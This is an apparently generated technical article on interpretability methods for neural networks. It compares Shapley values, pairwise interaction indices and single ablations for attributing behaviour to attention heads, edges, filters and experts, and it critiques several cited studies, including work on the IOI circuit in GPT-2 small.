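For each of the ten heads, Aghilar and colleagues report the smallest and largest marginal contribution over the 512 sets of other heads it can join, as well as its contribution when the other nine are ablated. Each of the 512 sets comes before the head in at least one order, so the smallest and largest contributions are also the head's lowest and highest sequential scores across all 3.6 million orders.

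| Head | Role | Minimum | Alone | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.27 | −0.05 | 0.53 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.21 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.25 | −0.24 | 0.78 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | 0.37 | 0.46 | 1.13 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | 0.32 | 0.47 | 1.82 |
| 8.10 | S-inhibition | 0.27 | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.22 | 0.37 | 1.51 |
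| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.16 | 0.32 | 1.12 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.04 | −0.02 | 0.44 |

Every head's contribution depends substantially on which others are intact. The range of contributions is narrowest for head 4.11, at 0.48 logits, and widest for head 8.6, at 1.50. Six heads raise the average logit difference in every combination, so the order affects only how much credit they get. The other four raise it in some combinations and lower it in others.

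The scores that name movers get alone make sense given their role, because a name mover may copy the wrong name without the S-inhibition heads to steer it. Aghilar and colleagues instead explain head 9.6's minimum of −1.21 by calling the head a backup, but their own table lists it as a name mover, as Wang and colleagues did. Its maximum of 0.19 is surprisingly low for a main name mover. The eight backup heads were not among the ten heads, so they kept running and may have made up for much of the effect of removing it.

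Aghilar and colleagues score a head alone by ablating the other nine, which gives an add-one-in score. They describe this as the result of ordinary activation patching and conclude that single-head tests miss heads such as 10.0 and 9.9. But an ordinary single ablation gives a leave-one-out score, which they don't report. Their data show that add-one-in scores can miss these heads, but not whether ordinary ablations do.

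They also calculated I_ij(T) for all 45 pairs of heads. For each pair, they took the largest positive interaction over all sets T as its synergy and the size of the most negative one as its redundancy.

| Roles | Pairs | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 4 | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 1 | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Name mover and name mover | 3 | 0.272 | 0.165 |
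| S-inhibition and S-inhibition | 6 | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 1 | 0.000 | 0.226 |

Heads at successive steps of the circuit are synergistic because each later head depends on the earlier one's output. The duplicate-token head and the induction head are redundant, which fits their shared role of detecting the repeated name. The name movers and S-inhibition heads show more synergy than redundancy in the paper's numbers, although a caption describes heads with the same role as mainly redundant. The name movers show a good deal of both, so whether two heads are synergistic or redundant can depend on which other heads are present.

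The results also depend on which heads the researcher includes. When Aghilar and colleagues extended the study to 26 heads, the score of head 8.6 alone fell from 0.47 to 0.02, and that of head 9.9 alone fell from −0.05 to −0.53. The scores fell because testing a head alone now meant ablating 25 other heads instead of nine.

Head 10.7, the head on the three-edge path, was one of the added heads and is one of two in the study that normally reduce the model's preference for the correct name. But with the other 25 heads ablated, it raised the logit difference by 1.05, and its contribution across combinations ranged from −2.02 to 1.78. This may be because it suppresses whichever name it attends to, which would help the model when that name is wrong.

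The ranges for 26 heads are less reliable than those for ten. The larger study should include every combination from the smaller one, so its minimum for head 9.6 should be no higher than the smaller study's −1.21, but it is −1.06. Aghilar and colleagues must therefore have sampled from the 67 million combinations or used different prompts. If they sampled, the true ranges are probably wider.

### Can a score for each pair replace the orders?

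Listing a minimum and maximum for every head is clumsy, and listing every interaction term is far worse. Researchers have therefore extended the Shapley value to pairs. The three common versions each give a pair one number that summarises its interaction across all contexts.

The Shapley interaction index is a weighted average of I_ij(T) over all sets T, with the same total weight on each size of T. The Shapley–Taylor index averages the same quantities but gives more weight to small sets. Faith-Shap instead fits scores for single components and pairs so that their sums reproduce v as closely as possible. The fit matches v(∅) and v(N) exactly and gives the most weight to sets that are nearly empty or nearly full.

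All three methods are exact if components interact only in pairs. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2023) places such methods in a wider sequence, the n-Shapley values, which score every set of up to n features. With n = 1 these are ordinary Shapley values, and with n equal to the number of features they are the interaction terms d(S). Increasing n changes the scores only if the model has interactions among more than n features, so the sequence also shows how many features interact at once. Bordt and von Luxburg found that a random forest trained to predict income relied on interactions among many features, so stopping at pairs would have left much of its behaviour unexplained.

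Suppose a model computes the exclusive-or of three inputs, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the output is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If a researcher replaces missing inputs with random values, the average output is 1/2 unless all three inputs are known. When the output is 1, the total effect is therefore 1/2, and all of it comes from the three inputs jointly.

| Method | Each input | Each pair | All three | Sum of scores |
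|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/6 | – | – | 1/2 |
| Shapley interaction index, up to pairs | 1/6 | 1/4 | – | 5/4 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 0 | 1/6 | – | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | −1/12 | 1/4 | – | 1/2 |
| Interaction terms | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

All three indices give each pair a positive score, even though no pair has any effect without the remaining input. The indices have no separate term for the joint effect of all three inputs, so they include it in the pair scores. The Shapley–Taylor scores would be the same for a function in which each pair did add 1/6 and the three inputs had no further joint effect.

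Aghilar and colleagues' statement that Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap give each pair zero here holds only if the researcher also scores the three inputs as a set. If the scores stop at pairs, the Shapley–Taylor formula that Baniecki and colleagues give yields 1/6. The pair scores are unsatisfactory either way because they leave out the interaction or make it look pairwise.

Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, prove a general version of this limit. Shapley values are guaranteed to answer questions about a function correctly only if the function has no interactions. Faith-Shap, which scores sets of up to k features, has the same guarantee only if no interaction involves more than k features. They suggest training an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, on the same data. If the additive model matches the original model's accuracy or reproduces its predictions, Shapley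 values should be trustworthy. They found a large gap between the two kinds of model when recognising birds in photographs. Matching predictions is the better test, because a model can use interactions even if another model achieves the same accuracy without them.

The three-edge experiment produces a more striking failure, because the interaction between two edges reverses when the remaining edge is present.

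| Pair | I with the other edge removed | I with the other edge intact | Shapley interaction index | Shapley–Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ and e₂ | 68.0 | −68.5 | −0.25 | 22.5 |
| e₁ and e₃ | 68.2 | −68.3 | −0.05 | 22.7 |
| e₂ and e₃ | 68.4 | −68.1 | 0.15 | 22.9 |

If one edge is removed, the model needs both of the others, so they are synergistic. If that edge is intact, either of the others is enough, so they are redundant. The Shapley interaction index averages these two cases and comes out close to zero. Faith-Shap gives the same pair scores here and about 23 points to each edge, which makes the edges look independent. Shapley–Taylor gives a strongly synergistic score because it puts twice as much weight on the case with the other edge removed. Swapping two neighbours in the order can move 68 points from one edge to the other.

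Aghilar and colleagues argue that no single number can represent all this, and propose reporting a component's minimum score, its score alone and its maximum score. For each input of the three-way exclusive-or, measured by the reduction in squared error, these are 0, 0 and 1/2. The three scores correctly show that the input is useless alone but valuable in combination with certain other inputs. But an input to a two-way exclusive-or has the same scores, so they don't reveal how many inputs have to act together.

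Aghilar and colleagues report that their method recovers up to 411 times as much of the signal as pairwise indices on a network trained on the three-way function. Their theorem suggests a much smaller advantage, since it gives 1/2 for their measure and 1/4 in absolute value for three of the indices. The pair scores are positive for some inputs and negative for others, so they may have cancelled out when the team averaged them.

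### Interactions that depend on the measurement

As with logits and probabilities, components can contribute independently on one scale and interact strongly on another. Chang and colleagues give a more extreme example, the function

f = 10σ(7x₁ + 6x₂) + 10σ(2x₃ + 0.1x₄),

where each x is 1 if the input is present and 0 if it is absent, and σ is the sigmoid, which squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Inside each pair of brackets, the inputs simply add up, and x₁ contributes 7 while x₃ contributes 2. After the squashing, x₁ and x₂ have an interaction of about −5, because either one alone already pushes the sigmoid close to its maximum. The Shapley value of x₁ is then 2.51, lower than the 3.73 of x₃.

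Accuracy is an even cruder scale, since it records only which name has the higher logit. In one of their proofs, Chen, Jin and colleagues rely on the fact that the top prediction can't change if every logit moves by less than half the gap between the top two. This insensitivity could produce the pattern in their three-edge results. Suppose the edges have no effect on 31% of prompts, while on the rest the logit difference is 4 and each removed edge lowers it by 3, regardless of the others.

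| Edges removed | Logit difference on the affected 69% of prompts | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | −2 | 31% |
| 3 | −5 | 31% |

The edges in this invented example don't interact in logits, but their accuracies are almost the same as the published ones. The published accuracies are therefore not enough to establish that the edges interact in logits, though the example doesn't explain why edges on one path would have separate effects. ACDC's dependence on the order of removal is similarly ambiguous, because KL divergence is also nonlinear in the logits.

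A contribution that changes sign is stronger evidence of interaction. If v is additive on one scale, an order-preserving change of scale can alter the size of a component's contributions but not their sign. A component that helps in one context and harms in another, as in exclusive-or, therefore interacts with others on every such scale. Four of the ten heads change sign. But the argument applies to a single prompt, and the head scores are averages over prompts. If a head helps on some prompts and harms on others, a change in the relative size of these effects could reverse the sign of the average without reversing the sign on any prompt.

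The interaction terms also depend on the stand-in value. In the three-way exclusive-or, random replacement values gave every pair an interaction term of zero. If the researcher replaces missing inputs with 0 instead, and the actual inputs are all 1, the function becomes the odd-number example. Each input now has a term of 1, each pair has −2 and the three together have 4. For the same function and input, a researcher who used zeros would report strong redundancy between every two inputs, while one who used random values would report none.

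Aghilar and colleagues tested two ways of drawing replacement values on small synthetic functions. Switching between them changed redundancy scores by a median of 9.8% and synergy scores by a median of 5.4%. These changes are modest, but the functions have at most eight inputs and are far simpler than a language model.

### From dependence to mechanism

Even an interaction that holds up under several metrics and ablations shows only that one component's effect depends on another. According to Chang and colleagues, negative interactions commonly arise because the components do the same job or because their combined effect saturates. Self-repair produces negative interactions too.

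Interactions measured by ablation also don't show which component depends on the other. I_ij(T) is symmetric, so the presence of j changes i's contribution by exactly as much as the presence of i changes j's. If the components are in different layers, only the earlier one can feed the later one, but they might instead interact because both feed a third component, without either affecting the other.

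Baniecki and colleagues have developed directional scores, which measure how feature j changes the attribution of feature i, rather than how it changes the model's output. They apply these scores to the function x₁ + x₁x₂², where the joint term is worth 1 at the input (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). With Shapley values, each feature changes the other's attribution by 1/2. With integrated gradients, x₂ changes the attribution of x₁ by 1/3, while x₁ changes the attribution of x₂ by 2/3. This asymmetry comes from how integrated gradients divides the joint term, so it isn't evidence that x₁ acts on x₂ inside the model.

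Finding the mechanism takes a different experiment, such as ablating i while holding j's output at its value in the intact model, then comparing the result with an ordinary ablation of i. If the damage differs, j was responding to the loss of i. If it doesn't, the two components probably interact further downstream, or only in the metric. Gong and colleagues tested the IOI backups this way.

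## Can Shapley values be computed for a real network, and is a cheaper check enough?

To compute exact Shapley values, a researcher has to measure v for every possible set of intact components. There are 2ⁿ sets for n components, so each extra component doubles the number of measurements. The ten heads that Aghilar and colleagues tested form 1,024 sets, which is manageable. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³. At a million sets per second, measuring them all would take about 7 × 10²⁹ years.

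Computing exact Shapley values for 144 attention heads generally requires measuring the model's behaviour with each of the 2^144 subsets of heads intact, while leave-one-out scores take only 145 measurements. Researchers who want Shapley values for a whole network therefore estimate them from a sample of subsets.

### Sampling orders

The Shapley value is an average over orders, so a random sample of orders gives an estimate of it.

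1. Put the components in a random order.
2. Ablate them all, then restore them one at a time in that order, measuring v after each step.
3. Credit each component with the change at its step.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each component's scores.

Every order starts at v(∅) and ends at v(N), so each one needs only n − 1 new measurements. The scores from each order sum to the total effect, so the estimates do too, however few orders the researcher uses.

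Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far such an average is likely to be from the true value. If a component's marginal contributions all lie within a range of width R, then after m orders

P(|estimate − φᵢ| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²/R²).

For the probability of an error of ε or more to be at most δ, it is enough that

m ≥ R² ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With a range of 1, an error of 0.05 and 95% confidence, this gives 3.69/0.005, or about 740 orders, regardless of the number of components. Estimating the value of a single component requires measuring v only just before and just after that component's step in each order, so 740 orders take about 1,480 measurements. For 95% confidence that the estimates for all 144 heads are within 0.05 at once, it takes about 1,730 orders and 248,000 measurements.

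A range of 1 may be too small. If v is an accuracy between 0 and 1, a component that helps in some contexts and harms in others can contribute anything from −1 to 1. The range is then 2, which quadruples the number of orders needed. Logit differences have no fixed range.

The bound covers the worst case, and the spread of the sampled scores often justifies sampling fewer orders. In the three-edge experiment on GPT-2 small, each edge contributes about 68 percentage points in a third of the orders and almost nothing in the rest. The standard deviation is about 32 points, so roughly 160 orders would be enough to estimate an edge's Shapley value to within 5 points with 95% confidence.

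Moehle and colleagues suggest sampling marginal contributions directly instead of sampling whole orders. For each component, the researcher picks a random size, then a random set of that size from the other components, and measures the effect of adding the component to that set. In their test with ten components, this gave smaller errors for the same number of measurements. The estimates no longer sum exactly to the total, but rescaling them fixes this and makes them only slightly less accurate. Their formula for this method mistakenly subtracts the baseline from each score, even though a marginal contribution already excludes it.

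KernelSHAP, the general-purpose SHAP algorithm, turns the problem into a regression. It looks for the scores φᵢ that make v(∅) plus the scores of the intact components as close as possible to v(S). Each squared error has the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The scores must also sum to the total effect. With all the sets included, the solution is exactly the Shapley values, and with a sample of sets it is an estimate. The weights are largest for sets that are nearly empty or nearly full.

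Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, compared sampling orders with KernelSHAP and found neither clearly better. In a test with ten inputs, sampling orders gave smaller errors per sample, but each sample took ten times as many measurements, and KernelSHAP was more accurate for the same amount of computation.

Unlike KernelSHAP, sampling even a single order guarantees the correct total for each group of components that doesn't interact with the others. Mayer and Wüthrich demonstrate this with five inputs, the last three of which interact only among themselves. One order and its reverse gave those three inputs scores of −1.55, 1.48 and 0.34, while their Shapley values are −1.11, 0.60 and 0.78. The individual scores are inaccurate, but both sets sum to 0.27.

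### Do Shapley scores improve on single ablations?

Researchers have estimated Shapley values for the parts of several networks, but few have checked whether the results are better than a ranking by single ablations.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, scored the 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an image classifier. A filter is a unit that detects one pattern across an image. They ablated each filter by fixing its output at its average over a set of images, and used the network's accuracy as v.

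With so many filters, evaluating even one removal order takes a lot of computation, so they took two shortcuts. The first was to remove filters from the intact network in a random order and stop once accuracy had collapsed, counting the contributions of all remaining filters as zero. The second was a bandit algorithm, which keeps a confidence interval for each filter's score and continues sampling only the filters whose place in the top 100 is still uncertain. On a smaller network, the bandit algorithm cut the number of samples about tenfold, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the one from ordinary sampling.

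Removing the ten highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3 reduced its accuracy from 74% to 38%. Removing 20 reduced it to 8%, and removing 30 reduced it to the level of random guessing. Removing 20 filters at random made no difference.

In a separate test, Ghorbani and Zou compared their Shapley values with leave-one-out scores on four kinds of image, including zebras and carousels. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values reduced the network's ability to recognise each kind more than removing those with the highest leave-one-out scores. They plot this difference as curves but give numbers only for the comparison with conductance, a gradient-based method. For carousels, removing the top 20 filters by Shapley value left an accuracy of 8%, compared with 40% for conductance.

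Shapley values should have some advantage over leave-one-out scores in this kind of test, because they give credit to filters that can replace each other, and the test then removes those filters together.

### From brain lesions to language models

A separate line of work began in neuroscience, where researchers infer what a brain region does from what patients can no longer do after damage to it. Regions depend on one another, so studying them one at a time can mislead. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* presents a remedy, multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis (MSA), which treats regions as players and estimates their Shapley values from many combinations of damage. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* later applied MSA to movement problems after strokes, with 150 brain areas as players.

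Researchers can damage an artificial network in any combination of places, whereas patients' injuries don't cover every combination. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) used this to compare MSA with single ablations in a 19-neuron network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play. They estimated Shapley values from 1,000 orderings of the neurons.

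The two methods disagreed most about one output neuron. Ablating it alone had almost no effect, but it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. When Fakhar and Hilgetag ablated single connections instead, removing this neuron's connection to itself did the most damage.

The neuron stands for the action "do nothing". One input connection excites it, and a loop from the neuron to itself inhibits it. Without the loop, the neuron becomes too active and the player freezes. If the input is also missing, there is no excitation to inhibit and the network plays normally. In a simplified version, v is 0 if only the input is intact and 1 in the other three cases.

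| Procedure | Loop | Input |
|---|---|---|
| Add-one-in | 0 | −1 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Single ablations miss the input connection's effect entirely, while its Shapley value correctly shows that it tends to do harm. Fakhar and Hilgetag found the same signs in the real network. But the add-one-in score also shows the harm, and it requires one extra measurement instead of thousands.

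This mechanism explains the connections' scores better than the neuron's. Ablating the whole neuron removes both the loop and the input, so the mechanism doesn't explain why the neuron should rank first. The neuron's near-zero leave-one-out score is also correct if the question is whether the network can do without it.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, released MSA as a software package and applied it to much larger networks. The largest was Mixtral 8x7B, a language model. Each of its 32 layers contains eight "experts", sub-networks from which the model selects two for each token. They scored all 256 experts on arithmetic, identifying languages and naming capital cities, using 1,000 orders. This took just under nine days on one A100, a data-centre GPU, or about three seconds for each of some 256,000 ablated models.

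They then removed experts according to their arithmetic scores and tested the model on school mathematics problems, of which it normally solved about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing a single high-scoring expert. Removing the 40 highest-scoring experts reduced accuracy to zero.

One expert in the first layer stood out on every task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16%, from 87.8%, while removing any of the other seven experts in that layer made little difference. That 16% is a leave-one-out score, so at the same speed, 256 single ablations would have found the same expert in a few minutes. Dixit and colleagues don't compare their rankings with single ablations, so we can't tell from their results what the other nine days of computation added.

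The package can also score components on outputs with many parts. In a network that generates faces, Dixit and colleagues gave each of 1,987 filters a separate score for every pixel, then grouped filters with similar scores. Removing one group turned open smiles into closed ones. They also scored the neurons of small networks that read handwritten digits. Removing the 40 highest-scoring of 200 neurons reduced accuracy to chance when training had penalised large weights, but only to 50% when it had not. Here too, the tests show that the scores pick out important components, but not that they do this better than single ablations do.

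### An exact split inside one head

Exact Shapley values take little compute if the game has few players. *Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) divides the work of a single attention head among three players: its query, key and value. The query and key together determine which tokens the head attends to, and the value determines what information it moves from them.

Saurez and colleagues take each of a head's three inputs from either a normal prompt or a contrasting one, and run the head on every combination. That makes eight combinations per head, or 1,152 in total for GPT-2 small. For each one, they measure how far the head's output points in the direction that separates the right answer from the wrong one. They then use the Shapley formula for three components to compute each input's score.

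On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the query accounts for most of the name movers' contribution, and the key accounts for most of the S-inhibition heads' contribution.

This method avoids evaluating the 2¹⁴⁴ combinations of heads by giving each head its own game, so it cannot detect interactions between heads. It also measures each head's output rather than the model's behaviour after an ablation.

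Saurez and colleagues use the three scores as weights in a method for finding circuits. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the distance between its circuits and the full model was 0.06, where 0 is a perfect match, compared with 0.03 for two versions of edge attribution patching. They didn't compare the Shapley weights with single ablations of the query, key and value, or with equal weights, so it is unclear whether the Shapley step helps.

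Other researchers ablate many heads at once without calculating Shapley values. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that single ablations made the flow of information from images seem spread over many heads. Its method ranks heads by ablating 75% of them at a time. Fewer top-ranked heads were enough to reproduce the behaviour when the rankings came from ablating more than half of the heads at a time than when they came from ablating smaller shares.

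*ProxySPEX* (2025) fits a model of v that includes interactions between the heads of Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing which heads to delete with this model preserved more accuracy on a history exam than choosing them with a linear model, which scores each head separately. The result supports accounting for interactions, but the comparison didn't include leave-one-out scores.

### A check with two scores per component

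Much of the information in the Shapley value may be available from two measurements per component. In terms of the interaction terms d(S), the average of component i's add-one-in and leave-one-out scores is

d({i}) + ½ Σ d(S), summed over all sets S of two or more components that contain i.

The Shapley value differs from the average only in giving component i a share of 1/|S|, instead of ½, of each interaction among a set S of components. These shares are equal for a pair, so the average equals the Shapley value if no interaction involves more than two components.

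For 144 heads, this takes 290 measurements: one with all the heads intact, one with all of them ablated, and two for each head. Estimating Shapley values by sampling orderings of the heads would take hundreds of thousands of measurements to guarantee an error below 0.05 for every head.

If larger interactions exist, the average differs from the Shapley value by

Σ (½ − 1/|S|) d(S), summed over all sets S of three or more components that contain i.

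A three-way interaction contributes a sixth of its size to the error, and a very large one contributes almost half.

The average of an edge's add-one-in and leave-one-out scores can fall far below its Shapley value. In the three-edge data that Chen, Jin and colleagues collected, the averages are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.15 percentage points, whereas the Shapley values are all about 23. The shortfall is almost exactly a sixth of the magnitude of the joint term for the three edges, which is −136.5.

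This failure is at least easy to notice, because the three averages sum to about 0.6 points while the total effect is 68.8. The gap is the average of the two one-at-a-time residuals, so it appears whenever they aren't equal and opposite. Larger interactions can still exist without a gap, because those of opposite sign can cancel.

Running one order and its reverse takes about the same amount of compute and gives a better check. Each component in a pair comes after the other in exactly one of the two orders, so averaging the orders splits the pair's joint term equally. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that this average gives the exact Shapley values for any starting order if interactions involve at most two components. Moehle and colleagues tested their sampling methods on a function of this kind, so one order and its reverse would have given its exact Shapley values with 20 of the 1,024 possible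 measurements.

With a three-way interaction, the first and last components each get half of the joint term, and the middle one gets none. The result then depends on the order, so comparing several such pairs of orders tests for interactions among three or more components. In the three-edge data, each such pair gives nearly all the credit to whichever edge is in the middle, so pairs with different middle edges give different results.

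Standard software already uses similar shortcuts. According to Herren and colleagues, the SHAP library first samples the sets with only one feature present and those with only one missing, which are the sets used for the two one-at-a-time scores. If features interact only in pairs, its estimates are exact after this step. *PolySHAP* (2026) proves more generally that if KernelSHAP samples every set together with its complement, its estimates equal those from a regression that also fits every pairwise interaction. This holds for any value function and explains why pairing sets with their complements improves accuracy.

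### Deciding what to measure

Some questions don't need an attribution. If an engineer wants to know what would happen after deleting one head, the leave-one-out score gives the answer, and a Shapley value would be misleading. Ablating 20 particular filters together shows the effect of deleting them all, also in a single measurement. The add-one-in score is enough to show what a component can do without the others.

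A reasonable way to find out how the components jointly produce the behaviour is to start with measurements that take little compute, then investigate further where they disagree.

1. **Measure both one-at-a-time scores.** Report the add-one-in and leave-one-out scores of every component, together with both residuals, and check whether the residuals are equal and opposite.
2. **Sample several orders, each with its reverse.** Report the lowest and highest score of each component as well as the average. For 144 heads, 20 orders and their reverses take about 5,700 measurements.
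3. **Group the components that substitute for one another.** If one component's score rises sharply when another is ablated, test them together, and treat them as one component if either can do the work of both.
4. **Enumerate what remains.** Choose about ten components or groups, measure every combination, and report the interaction terms. Shapley values are then exact and need no further measurements.

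The second step can miss an interaction that appears only in unusual contexts. If a component matters in a third of all orders, as each of the three edges does, ten random orders have a 98% chance of including at least one in which it matters. If it matters in only 1% of orders, a 95% chance requires about 300 random orders.

Grouping keeps the number of substitutes from affecting the other scores, as it did with copied components. However, the researcher chooses the groups, so they should report the scores both with and without grouping.

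Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, shows that the last step is practical for small circuits. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets and 78 pairs, whereas one of 400 edges has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets. He therefore trained language models to perform a task through fewer edges, then tested all 5,952 subsets of the 19 smallest circuits. Eleven of these circuits had no smaller subset that still worked. In the most redundant one, three of the 12 edges were enough.

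He also ablated every pair of edges in 48 circuits and compared the damage with the sum of the damage from ablating each edge alone. Every circuit, even those with only three edges, had at least one interacting pair. Reducing a circuit to its essential parts therefore doesn't make those parts independent, and single ablations would still describe them incompletely.

These circuits come from models that Senthil Kumar had altered by training. In the median case, the altered circuits chose the same answer as the original model on 96.5% of test prompts, but their internal interactions may differ from the original's. Enumerating heads in an unaltered model avoids this problem, but backup heads left out of the enumeration may still compensate for ablated ones, so it is worth repeating the measurements with the likely backups ablated throughout.
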